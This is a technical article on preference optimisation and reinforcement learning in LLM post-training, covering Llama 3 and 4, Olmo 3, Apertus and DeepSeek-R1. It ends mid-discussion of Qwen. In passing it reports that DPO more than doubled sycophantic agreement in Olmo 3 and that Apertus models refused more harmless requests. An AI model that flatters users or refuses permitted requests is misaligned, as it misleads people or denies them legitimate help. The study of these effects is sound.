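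This recipe already used automatic checks. Meta found that training the 405B model on its own coding answers did not help and could make it worse. Meta therefore ran each solution through a parser, a style checker and unit tests, and asked the model to revise any solution that failed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but right after revision. Only the dialogues that passed every check, about a million, entered the SFT data. Meta thus used the tests to select answers for the model to imitate, rather than to score its attempts during training, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

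### Two changes to the DPO loss

Meta set $\beta$ to 0.1, the usual default, and the learning rate to $10^{-5}$. This learning rate is 20 times the one used for Zephyr and twice the highest at which Razin and colleagues could train their small chat models stably. Learning rates aren't directly comparable across models and batch sizes, but a high rate could be one reason Meta needed to stabilize its runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes two changes to the loss for this purpose.

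The first change removes formatting tokens from the loss. Llama 3 uses special tokens to mark who is speaking and where a message ends, and both the chosen and the rejected answer contain them. When the loss included these tokens, Meta saw models repeat text at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. Meta hypothesizes that DPO pushes the probability of the same token up in one answer and down in the other. For example, DPO can widen the gap between two answers by making the end marker less likely after the rejected one. A model that generalizes this too broadly will keep writing after its answer is complete. In 2026, Saini and colleagues extended the same reasoning to frequent ordinary words.

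The second change adds an SFT term for the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.2:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - 0.2\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

Meta took this term from work that Pang and colleagues published earlier in 2024. It is meant to preserve the format of answers and prevent likelihood displacement. In the example pair from the earlier sections, the chosen answer has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −40. If the added term averages over tokens, it contributes $0.2 \times 2.0 = 0.40$, and the total loss is 0.91. When both answers lose 4 in log-probability, the DPO part stays at 0.51, but the added term rises to 0.44 and the total to 0.95. Training therefore pushes the model mildly to reverse the drift.

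If the term used the sum over tokens instead, it would contribute 8.0 and dominate the loss. In its description of the DPO stage, Meta does not specify which of the two it used.

### Why this was not purely offline training

Each DPO run used a fixed dataset, so training within a round was offline. Between rounds, however, Meta collected preferences on answers from its newest models. Meta notes that this made the data match the model in training more closely. The procedure is a form of iterative DPO.

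The match was still imperfect because the two answers in a pair came from different models, which Meta may have trained on different data, and because annotators had rewritten some of the chosen answers.

Meta trained its reward model on all of its preference data but used mainly the latest batches for DPO. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that offline training works best on answers close to those the model currently produces. Older comparisons remain useful for training a reward model because it has to score many kinds of answers, including poor ones.

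Interconnects' *A recipe for frontier model post-training* compares these rounds to the online DPO that academic groups were studying, but describes Meta's process as very manual, with far more work on the data between rounds. In academic versions, a reward model usually labels the new answers, whereas Meta's annotators supplied new judgements in every round. Gains from one round to the next could therefore come from fresher answers, more human data or better SFT examples, and Meta published no experiment that separates these causes.

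### Meta's comparison of DPO with PPO

Meta also tried PPO for Llama 3, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests such as IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can check, like a minimum word count. Meta adds in the introduction to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that more complex reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale.

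By the first section's estimates, PPO with four 405-billion-parameter models would take about 16 terabytes of memory, at 40 bytes per parameter, and DPO would take about 8, at 20 bytes. PPO would therefore need roughly 200 processors with 80 gigabytes each, and DPO roughly 100, not counting memory for intermediate results. Meta's recipe did require a lot of generation for rejection sampling, but this happened between training runs, so Meta did not have to run generation and training at the same time.

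A member of the Llama 3 post-training team, quoted by Interconnects, said the team chose the simple loop because it made results reproducible as well as performing best in its tests. It also let people responsible for coding, mathematics and other skills work independently and feed their data into the same loop. Academic comparisons of algorithms don't measure this advantage, but it matters to a large team.

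Meta gives no scores or settings for the comparison with PPO, so outsiders cannot judge how well it tuned either method. But inexperience probably doesn't explain PPO's poorer result, because Meta had used PPO for Llama 2 and the first Llama 3 models. The finished 405B model scored 88.6 on IFEval, against 88.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 85.6 for GPT-4o. The whole recipe produced this score, not DPO alone, but the model still matched the leading ones of mid-2024 on this benchmark without any online reinforcement learning.

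Interconnects took a more qualified view at the time, saying that fairly new teams made such choices mostly for simplicity. It said DPO scales more easily, but online reinforcement learning can ultimately achieve better results.

### Llama 4 and the return to online reinforcement learning

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the post announcing the models, describes a new post-training order for Llama 4 Maverick: lightweight SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then lightweight DPO. Maverick has 400 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token.

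Meta changed the order because it found that SFT and DPO "can over-constrain the model" and leave it too little room to explore during online reinforcement learning. Meta saw the harm mainly in reasoning, coding and mathematics. Reinforcement learning can reinforce a good solution only if the model sometimes produces one. If a model solves a hard problem in 5% of its attempts, 16 attempts have a 56% chance of including at least one success. If earlier training has made its answers so uniform that only 0.1% of attempts succeed, the chance falls to 1.6%, and the model will rarely get a useful signal from that problem.

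To avoid this, Meta used Llama models as judges to label its data by difficulty. It removed more than half of the data as too easy and ran SFT on the rest. During reinforcement learning, it alternated between training the model and using it to filter the prompts, keeping only those of medium or high difficulty. Meta reports a "step change in performance" from this stage but gives no figures comparing it with the older recipe.

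Meta still used DPO in a smaller role at the end of training, to handle what it calls corner cases of response quality and to help balance reasoning ability with conversation. DPO could no longer restrict exploration there, because exploration took place earlier, during reinforcement learning. Meta thus objected to heavy SFT and DPO before reinforcement learning, not to all use of DPO.

Meta went further with Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters that was still in training at the time. It removed 95% of the SFT data and followed light SFT with large-scale reinforcement learning. Meta mentions no DPO stage. It also had to rebuild its software so that different models could run on separate processors without waiting for each other, which it credits with a roughly tenfold gain in training efficiency. This work reduced the difficulty of scaling reinforcement learning,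 which had been an argument for DPO in 2024.

Neither the post nor the paper shows how Llama 3's recipe would have performed on Llama 4. Meta also changed several things at once, including using fresher answers, harder prompts and a different algorithm that it did not name. Later in 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta found that online DPO performed about as well as GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter model, so dropping DPO's loss may have mattered less than using fresher answers.

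### What Meta has published about the Muse models

Meta has disclosed little about how it post-trained its 2026 models. The fullest account, *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026), describes large-scale reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and penalizes long thinking. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and finally lengthened its solutions again and improved further.

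In the same post, Meta reports results relevant to the worry about exploration. As reinforcement learning continued, Muse Spark became more likely both to solve a training problem in a single attempt and to solve it at least once in 16 attempts. Meta concludes that the model became more reliable without losing diversity in its reasoning. Accuracy also rose on tasks outside the training data. But Meta does not name the reinforcement learning algorithm or mention an SFT stage or DPO.

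Later publications add few details about method. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) lists skills that the company trained for, such as delegating work to other agents and deciding when to write a script instead of clicking through a program. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* has more than 150 pages on risks, robustness and behaviour, but no chapter on training methods. *Life After Llama*, a DeepLearning.AI article, includes Muse Spark's training data and methods among the details that Meta did not disclose.

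In October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) described the company's most capable models as building on its earlier work in pretraining and reinforcement learning. Meta compared scores on tasks it had targeted in post-training with scores on tasks it had not. Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than the trend for the earlier Muse Spark 1.3 would predict, which Meta attributes to a larger and stronger pretrained model. The comparison measures how well gains from post-training transfer, whatever method produced them. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), on the low-cost Muse Ember, mostly covers benchmark scores and prices.

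Nobody outside Meta can therefore tell whether the Muse models go through a DPO stage. The lack of any mention is only weak evidence against one, because a product announcement could easily leave out a short final stage like Llama 4's.

### The variants missing from Meta's recipes

Meta's description of DPO for Llama 3 starts from the original loss and adds the mask and the SFT term. The Llama 4 post refers simply to DPO. Neither account mentions IPO, KTO, ORPO or SimPO. Timing may explain SimPO's absence, because it came out in May 2024, when Meta had probably finished most of its six rounds. IPO had been public since October 2023 and KTO since February 2024, early enough for Meta to test them, but Meta does not report doing so.

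Meta cites research on one of DPO's weaknesses, the falling probability of chosen answers, by Pang and colleagues and by Pal and colleagues, who proposed the variant DPOP. Like CPO and ORPO, Meta's version of DPO includes an SFT term, but it keeps the reference model that they drop.

Some of the other variants solve problems that Meta did not have. KTO removes the need for preference pairs, but Meta could pay annotators to produce pairs in every round. ORPO removes the separate SFT stage, where Meta added most of Llama 3's coding and reasoning data. SimPO uses about a tenth less memory than DPO, which is much less than Meta had already saved by dropping PPO.

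## Published recipes that kept an offline preference stage

After Meta reduced DPO to a light final step, other developers kept an offline preference stage, and several borrowed from the papers on DPO variants. Some also published their data and settings, so outsiders can see what the stage contributed. The table's entries for SmolLM3, LFM2 and Nemotron 3 are based on a summary by Lambert.

| Model | Date | Place of the stage | Loss | Source of the idea |
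|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | Between SFT and RLVR | Length-normalized DPO | Division by length, as in SimPO |
| SmolLM3 | July 2025 | After SFT | DPO-type, on reasoning traces | Pairs similar to Olmo 3's |
| LFM2 | November 2025 | Before a final RLVR stage | Length-normalized DPO | Semi-online data |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | Between SFT and RLVR | DPO | Delta learning |
| Nemotron 3 | December 2025 | One offline stage | DPO and binary classifier optimization | Mixed preference optimization |
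| Instella-MoE | September 2026 | After SFT | DPO | Olmo 3's pairs |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | October 2026 | After reinforcement learning, before online DPO | Length-normalized DPO | SimPO and Tülu 3 |
| Limite 1B | November 2026 | Between distillation and reinforcement learning | Length-normalized DPO | LN-DPO, with Olmo 3's pairs |

Length normalization was the most widely adopted change, but these developers added it to DPO and kept the reference model, which SimPO drops. No model in the table uses the published loss of IPO, KTO, ORPO or SimPO.

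NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 combines two kinds of loss in its offline preference stage. One is binary classifier optimization, a pointwise loss that, like KTO, learns from single answers labelled good or bad. A reward model that writes out its judgement scored the data. NVIDIA may have dropped this stage since then. The RLHF Book's outline of Nemotron 3 Ultra, from June 2026, goes straight from SFT to distillation from more than ten specialist models, though an outline could leave out a small stage.

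### A developer's test of length normalization

Apertus is a family of fully open models from ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Before they settled on a loss, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, compared ordinary DPO with its length-normalized form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LN}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\frac{\Delta_w}{|y_w|} - \frac{\Delta_l}{|y_l|}\right)\right)\right]$$

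The team trained the SFT version of the older Apertus 1.0 8B with each loss and averaged its scores on 16 benchmarks. The best of 60 runs with ordinary DPO raised the average by 4.1 points, while the best of 22 runs with the normalized loss raised it by 5.5. Because the normalized loss had fewer runs, more tuning cannot explain its lead, although the team did not repeat its runs with different seeds.

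The best normalized run led despite scoring lower than the best ordinary run on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark (30.2% against 37.7%). It raised the instruction-following score on IFEval from 60.1% to 64.1%, while the ordinary run lowered it to 58.0%. It also lost less on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language on which higher is better. The SFT model scored 78.5% on that test, the normalized run 73.2% and the ordinary run 64.4%.

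The winning $\beta$ was 25. As in SimPO, it multiplies a per-token average, so for two answers of 250 tokens each it has the same effect as DPO's usual $\beta$ of 0.1. Limite's $\beta$ of 5 corresponds to 0.001 for reasoning traces of 5,000 tokens.

### The delta learning hypothesis

The other idea that spread concerns the data. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI collected answers to 271,000 prompts from a pool of 22 models, some far stronger than the one being trained. Scoring the answers with GPT-4o cost about $10,000, and the highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen one. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked whether the chosen answers need to be that good.

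They hypothesize that the gap in quality between the two answers, the delta, matters more than the quality of either. They propose that for some pairs, training the model to imitate the chosen answer does not help, because the model can already do as well or better, but training it to prefer that answer to the rejected one still improves it beyond the chosen answer's quality.

In the simplest test, "quality" meant the number of bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per answer on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and using pairs in which both answers had three headings left it at 6.1. The model had learned from the original pairs to write more headings, but not how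 many to write.

The second test used real answers. DPO trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, so no chosen answer was better than what the 8B model already produced. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, a small gain in the predicted direction. SFT on the same answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2.

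Geng and colleagues then replaced Tülu 3's preference data. They kept its prompts and its 8-billion-parameter SFT model, took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from a smaller one, and used no judge. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks:

| Preference data | Average of the model writing the chosen answers | Tülu 3 8B after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | | 57.2 |
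| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | | 63.0 |

Training on the cheap pairs worked as well as training on the expensive ones. However, the "weak" Qwen 2.5 3B is about level with the SFT model on average but scores 63.1% on the MATH benchmark, where the SFT model scores 31.2%. Some of the improvement in mathematics could therefore be ordinary learning from a better teacher. That explanation fits the GSM8K results less well, because Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7% there and the SFT model 76.0%. SFT on Llama's answers lowered the score to 70.3%, while DPO on the Llama pairs raised it to 81.5%.

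Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved until the average rating gap between chosen and rejected answers reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Two datasets made the model worse. Their chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and their rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, so both were much better than anything the trained model could write. Both answers became less probable during these runs, the displacement that Razin and colleagues studied, so the model unlearned good behaviour.

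The absolute quality of the chosen answers made little difference except at the extremes. Qwen 1.5B's answers were too weak, and its pairs helped less than their quality gap would predict. The recipe also worked on OLMo 2, an earlier model from the institute, and with SimPO in place of DPO.

### Why two poor teachers can help a better student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier, a model that answers yes or no according to which side of a plane an input falls on. Under their assumptions about the inputs, the classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and the true weights. Training the student to prefer one teacher's labels to another's moves its weights, on average, in the direction of the first teacher's weights minus the second's. If the first teacher is more accurate, this direction points partly towards the true weights, even if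 both teachers are poor.

Suppose the student is right 70.5% of the time, the better teacher 66.7%, and the worse teacher guesses. If their errors are unrelated, the right amount of training lifts the student to 72.2%, above both teachers, whereas imitating the better teacher would eventually pull it down to 66.7%. But the teachers' errors also build up in the student's weights, and after a little over three times that amount of training, its accuracy is 69.7%, lower than at the start.

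In a space with many dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to each other, so it is reasonable to assume that randomly chosen classifiers make unrelated errors. Language models trained on similar text may share many mistakes, so for them the proof explains how the effect could arise but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Delta learning in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute used preference training to improve reasoning in Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), most developers of reasoning models had left out preference training because they saw it as a way to match human taste.

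Further SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B made Olmo's reasoning model, Think, worse. The Olmo team therefore used these traces as the chosen answers and traces from Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected ones. It could not have assembled a pool as varied as Tülu 3's, because few openly available models showed their reasoning at the time. The team trained for one pass and tuned the size of the dataset, since stopping early gave better results, as the classifier example would suggest.

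These are some of the 7-billion-parameter model's scores after each stage, in per cent:

| Benchmark | SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFEval, instruction following | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| IFBench, instruction following | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
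| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

Across all 17 reported scores, DPO added 2.2 points on average and reinforcement learning another 2.8. Nearly all the gain in programming came from DPO. DPO slightly lowered both instruction-following scores, but reinforcement learning raised them by more than 12 points each. The team also found that reinforcement learning improved the model more when it followed DPO than when it followed SFT directly. Meta had reported the opposite effect with Llama 4, where heavy SFT and DPO left too little room for exploration. The two developers used different data and models, so each finding may hold only for its own recipe.

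### What changed between the paper and the pipeline

In their July 2026 talk *Research in the Wild*, Scott Geng and Nathan Lambert described taking preference training from a paper into Olmo 3. In the paper, it was a single step that started from a fixed model, but in Olmo 3, other people were changing the SFT model at the same time. Geng and Lambert reported a case in which SFT model A scored lower than SFT model B, but A was much better than B after both were trained with DPO. A team that picks the best SFT model before starting DPO can therefore pick the wrong one. This is also a problem for studies that compare losses from one starting model, because the ranking of losses could change with a different one. The slides give no scores for the case, so the size of the difference is unclear.

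Some faults did not show up in benchmarks. Models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen, names they could have picked up from answers written by other models, so the Olmo team had to filter such names out of the chosen answers. One version did better on hallucination tests but seemed to invent more in ordinary use, which Geng and Lambert attribute to a bias towards length. They also found it hard to predict the effect of mixing different kinds of prompts. Another problem appeared in the training loss only at larger scale, and the fix involved settings for how the processors communicate and divide up the model.

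The final data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without long reasoning, went beyond the simple recipe by combining two kinds of preference pairs, which improved different things. For the first kind, the team included weak models' answers among those GPT rated and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. For the second, it built pairs based on model size. The 7-billion-parameter model's dataset had 125,000 pairs of each kind and 10,000 from longer conversations, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

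That paper also found that the model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO, and the later reinforcement learning did not undo this. Pairs built by model size raised the rate more than GPT-rated pairs did. A pair made from two different models reflects every consistent difference between them, not just the difference in ability. The heading experiment showed how much DPO can amplify such a difference.

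### Reusing Olmo's pairs

The Olmo team released its preference pairs, so others could try them on different models. The Instella-MoE team trained its model with DPO on the pairs from the 7-billion-parameter Think model, and its benchmark accuracy fell below the SFT version's. The same recipe had not caused this in a dense model. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Training normally includes extra adjustments that keep the load on these sub-networks even. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) notes that developers set those adjustments for the much higher learning rates of pretraining and SFT. After the team switched them off, DPO improved helpfulness and preserved reasoning. The controlled comparisons of losses described earlier would not have revealed this problem because they used dense models.

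*Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model built only for mathematics. The team first distilled 5.5 million solutions from a 3-billion-parameter teacher. They then ran one short pass of length-normalized DPO on the mathematics pairs from Olmo's 32-billion-parameter Think model, with 140 updates on 128 pairs each, or about 18,000 pairs in total. Three rounds of reinforcement learning followed, with short SFT stages in between. The finished model scored 94% on AIME 2026, which reflects all the stages together.

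### What each stage added to Apertus 1.5

Apertus 1.5 has 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. Its developers put preference training after reinforcement learning, the reverse of the order in Olmo 3. The 70B model went through an offline stage before online DPO, while the 8B model went through online DPO only. The 8B model alone then had a final step called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). In this step, a judge model wrote feedback on each answer according to a published charter of values, and the 8B model learned to answer as though it had already seen the feedback.

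| Score after each stage, % | Average of 37 development tests | Average of 6 held-out tests | IFEval | AlpacaEval | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, SFT | 47.3 | 48.2 | 80.2 | 20.0 | 43.2 | 67.9 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning | 49.3 | 50.2 | 85.8 | 20.6 | 47.0 | 69.1 |
| 8B, DPO | 54.8 | 52.6 | 89.6 | 32.7 | 54.2 | 71.1 |
| 8B, SDPO | 55.0 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 42.7 | 50.2 | 68.2 |
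| 70B, SFT | 52.2 | 53.2 | 83.5 | 22.6 | 44.2 | 72.4 |
| 70B, reinforcement learning | 55.3 | 55.7 | 90.8 | 25.9 | 56.2 | 75.2 |
| 70B, DPO | 61.2 | 56.4 | 89.8 | 59.4 | 63.2 | 66.7 |

On the development tests, DPO added more than reinforcement learning did, 5.5 points versus 2.0 for the 8B model and 5.9 versus 3.1 for the 70B. On the held-out tests, which the team never used to choose between models, the gain from DPO shrank to 2.4 points for the 8B model and 0.7 for the 70B, while the gain from reinforcement learning hardly shrank.

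Part of the difference comes from the choice of tests. The held-out set covers knowledge, mathematics and multilingual questions but not chat, where DPO helped most. The 70B model gained 33.5 points on AlpacaEval and 38.8 on Arena-Hard, both scored by an AI judge. These two tests account for about 2 points of its 5.9-point gain. Its score on BIG-Bench Hard fell by 8.5 points. Both models also became markedly more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

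### Shorter answers after reinforcement learning, longer ones after DPO

Reinforcement learning had shortened the 70B model's chat answers from an average of 367 tokens to 253. Preference training then nearly doubled them, to 495. In a separate test, offline DPO by itself produced answers of 501 tokens, so the offline stage was enough to cause the change. AI judges rate long answers higher, which probably explains part of the rise on AlpacaEval. Xu, Turki and colleagues point out that the longer answers still followed instructions, since the IFEval score dropped by only one point.

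Length normalization did not prevent the increase. It removes the loss's direct dependence on length, but a model can still learn to write longer answers if the chosen answers tend to be longer or more detailed. For each prompt, Apertus collected answers from 24 models and paired the highest-scored with the lowest-scored. The average gap was 3.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5, close to the maximum of 4. Geng and colleagues, using a different judge, had found no further benefit beyond a gap of 0.55.

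The team wanted longer answers because online DPO on its own had made the 70B model's responses short and brittle. When the team applied the 8B model's best online settings to the older Apertus 1.0 70B, answers shrank from 280 to 160 tokens, and the coding score fell from 60.5% to 44.3%. A lower learning rate and a larger $\beta$ avoided the damage. For the 70B model after reinforcement learning, offline DPO averaged 56.1, online DPO 55.5 and a mixture of the two 55.6. These gaps are too small to rank the methods, but offline training was competitive on a 70B model, which is larger than any model in the comparisons of offline and online training described earlier.

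Online training had a clearer advantage in the 8B model. Starting from the same SFT version, offline DPO left the IFEval score unchanged at 80.0%, while online DPO raised it to 86.1% and reinforcement learning with automatic checks raised it to 85.8%. Online DPO used only a judge model's ratings of how helpful each answer was, without automatic checks. A different model had scored the offline data, and the online judge did at least as well as that model on outside preference benchmarks, so better labels may explain part of the advantage. The result still fits the earlier finding that fresh answers usually help. Running online DPO after reinforcement learning raised the score further, to 89.6%.

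### DPO in image generation

Developers of image generators use preference training too. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, lists DPO, GRPO and learned reward models among the post-training methods on which current systems depend. It counts Nano Banana, GPT-Image and the more open Qwen-Image among the leading systems. DPO has to be adapted for diffusion models, because they build a picture by removing noise in many steps and the probability of the finished picture is hard to compute. The adapted versions compare how well the model removes noise from the preferred and the rejected image. The review calls its account of closed systems "speculative", so it is better evidence about openly documented models than about Google's or OpenAI's.

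### A solid model but not the best one

Lambert, who helped develop Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, still judged DPO in 2026 to be "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model". Lambert thinks it works well in recipes like Olmo's, where training data from many different teacher models leave the model somewhat uneven, but may help less in cleaner recipes. Most large laboratories also have the engineering resources to use methods with higher peak performance. Lambert presents these as hypotheses, and testing them directly would require a frontier developer to publish the same model trained both ways.

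The Apertus results fit the first part of this judgement, since DPO gave a large improvement for fairly little compute to a model trained on answers from many other models. They provide little evidence about the second part, because Apertus 1.5 70B still trails the strongest models with downloadable weights on most tests, partly due to its pretraining.

Lambert also holds that the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data, and experiments with Tülu 3 and Apertus show roughly how much each matters. With the loss fixed, changing the preference data moved Tülu 3 8B's gain from 2.1 to 6.2 points. Changing the loss in Apertus's search moved the gain from 4.1 to 5.5. The starting model mattered more than the data or the loss. Training on preference pairs from the same two Qwen models raised OLMo 2 7B from 50.0 to 55.0 and Tülu 3 8B from 57.2 to 63.4, so 7.2 points of the final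 8.4-point gap existed before preference training.

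## Technical reports on the move to online reinforcement learning and checkable rewards

Olmo 3 and Apertus combined offline preference training with reinforcement learning. But the developers of the strongest open-weight models now build most of their post-training around online reinforcement learning, and their reports since 2025 rarely mention an offline preference stage.

Much of this training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program scores the model's answers, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution or running software tests. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes preference training as using a learned judge to teach taste, and RLVR as using a program to teach judgement.

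### One round of GRPO

The best-known algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in 2024 in its paper on DeepSeekMath. One round has four steps:

1. The current model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward $r_i$, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
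4. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In symbols, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If the model writes eight answers and two are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. These figures use the population standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. The sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight inside the square root, would give +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the factors that affect the estimate.

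| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | |

A group of answers that are all correct or all wrong provides no training signal. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. The division triples the differences from the mean when one answer in eight is correct, but only doubles them when four are.

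The update itself maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the version of the model that wrote the answers. The clipping comes from PPO. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a correct answer stops contributing once it has become 20% more likely, and a wrong one once it has become 20% less likely. Many implementations apply the ratio to each token instead of the whole answer.

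GRPO doesn't need PPO's critic because it uses the other answers in the group to estimate how well the model normally does on that prompt. When a program checks the answers, GRPO doesn't need a reward model either. It then uses only a policy and a reference model, as DPO does, but it still has to generate answers during training.

### Why fixed preference pairs cannot supply this signal

The advantage of +1.73 in the example depends on how often the current model succeeds. Once the model solves the problem in six of eight attempts, a correct answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and a mistake gets −1.73, so training concentrates on the remaining mistakes. A preference pair records only that one old answer was better than another, not the model's current success rate or its new mistakes. DPO's gradient weight for each pair changes during training, but the two answers stay the same.

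The mismatch between recorded answers and what the model would write itself grows with the length of the answers. Zhao and colleagues describe how each token changes the text that the model continues from, so small early changes can lead to very different answers. A model that gives each next token of a recorded 5,000-token solution a probability of 99.9% has only a 0.7% chance of reproducing the whole solution. Offline training therefore mostly teaches such a model how to continue texts it would not have written.

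In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, DPO with regularly refreshed pairs did about as well as GRPO in mathematics. This is an argument for generating new answers rather than for GRPO's formula.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its sequence of stages

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made RLVR the centre of attention in January 2025. The paper describes two models, both built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning and no SFT. The reward was the sum of two scores, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning in the required format.

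Training lasted 10,400 updates, each using 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. In the paper's revised version, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rises from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when only the model's most common answer to each problem is graded. The answers grew much longer, although DeepSeek never rewarded length.

This training was not strictly on-policy. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 updates, so the last update used answers that were 15 updates old. Lanchantin and colleagues would call this semi-online. DeepSeek also set the KL coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 updates, which let the model move far from its starting point. Because lower values of $\varepsilon$ cut off the gradient for many tokens, DeepSeek set it to 10 in the first reinforcement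 learning stage for R1, so clipping hardly ever applied.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek alternated between SFT and reinforcement learning:

| Version | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
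| Dev1 | SFT on a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0 | 57.5 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 63.5 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | SFT on selected reasoning answers and general data | 78.1 | 64.6 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general prompts | 79.8 | 65.9 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

None of the four stages uses offline preference training. Together they raised the AIME score only two points above R1-Zero's, but they greatly improved instruction following and chat. R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese mathematics olympiad, with 78.8% against 88.1%.

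The stage-by-stage comparison shows that reinforcement learning with a simple reward works on a very large model, which Meta had doubted a few months earlier when it chose DPO for Llama 3. The comparison doesn't include a DPO run, so it doesn't show how well DeepSeek would have done with online DPO and the same checks.

### From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3

Alibaba's Qwen models show the change within one developer. In 2024, Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 with offline DPO and then online GRPO. It used DPO for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, pairing solutions that passed the checks as chosen answers with failed ones as rejected answers. The online stage used a reward model to score qualities such as helpfulness.

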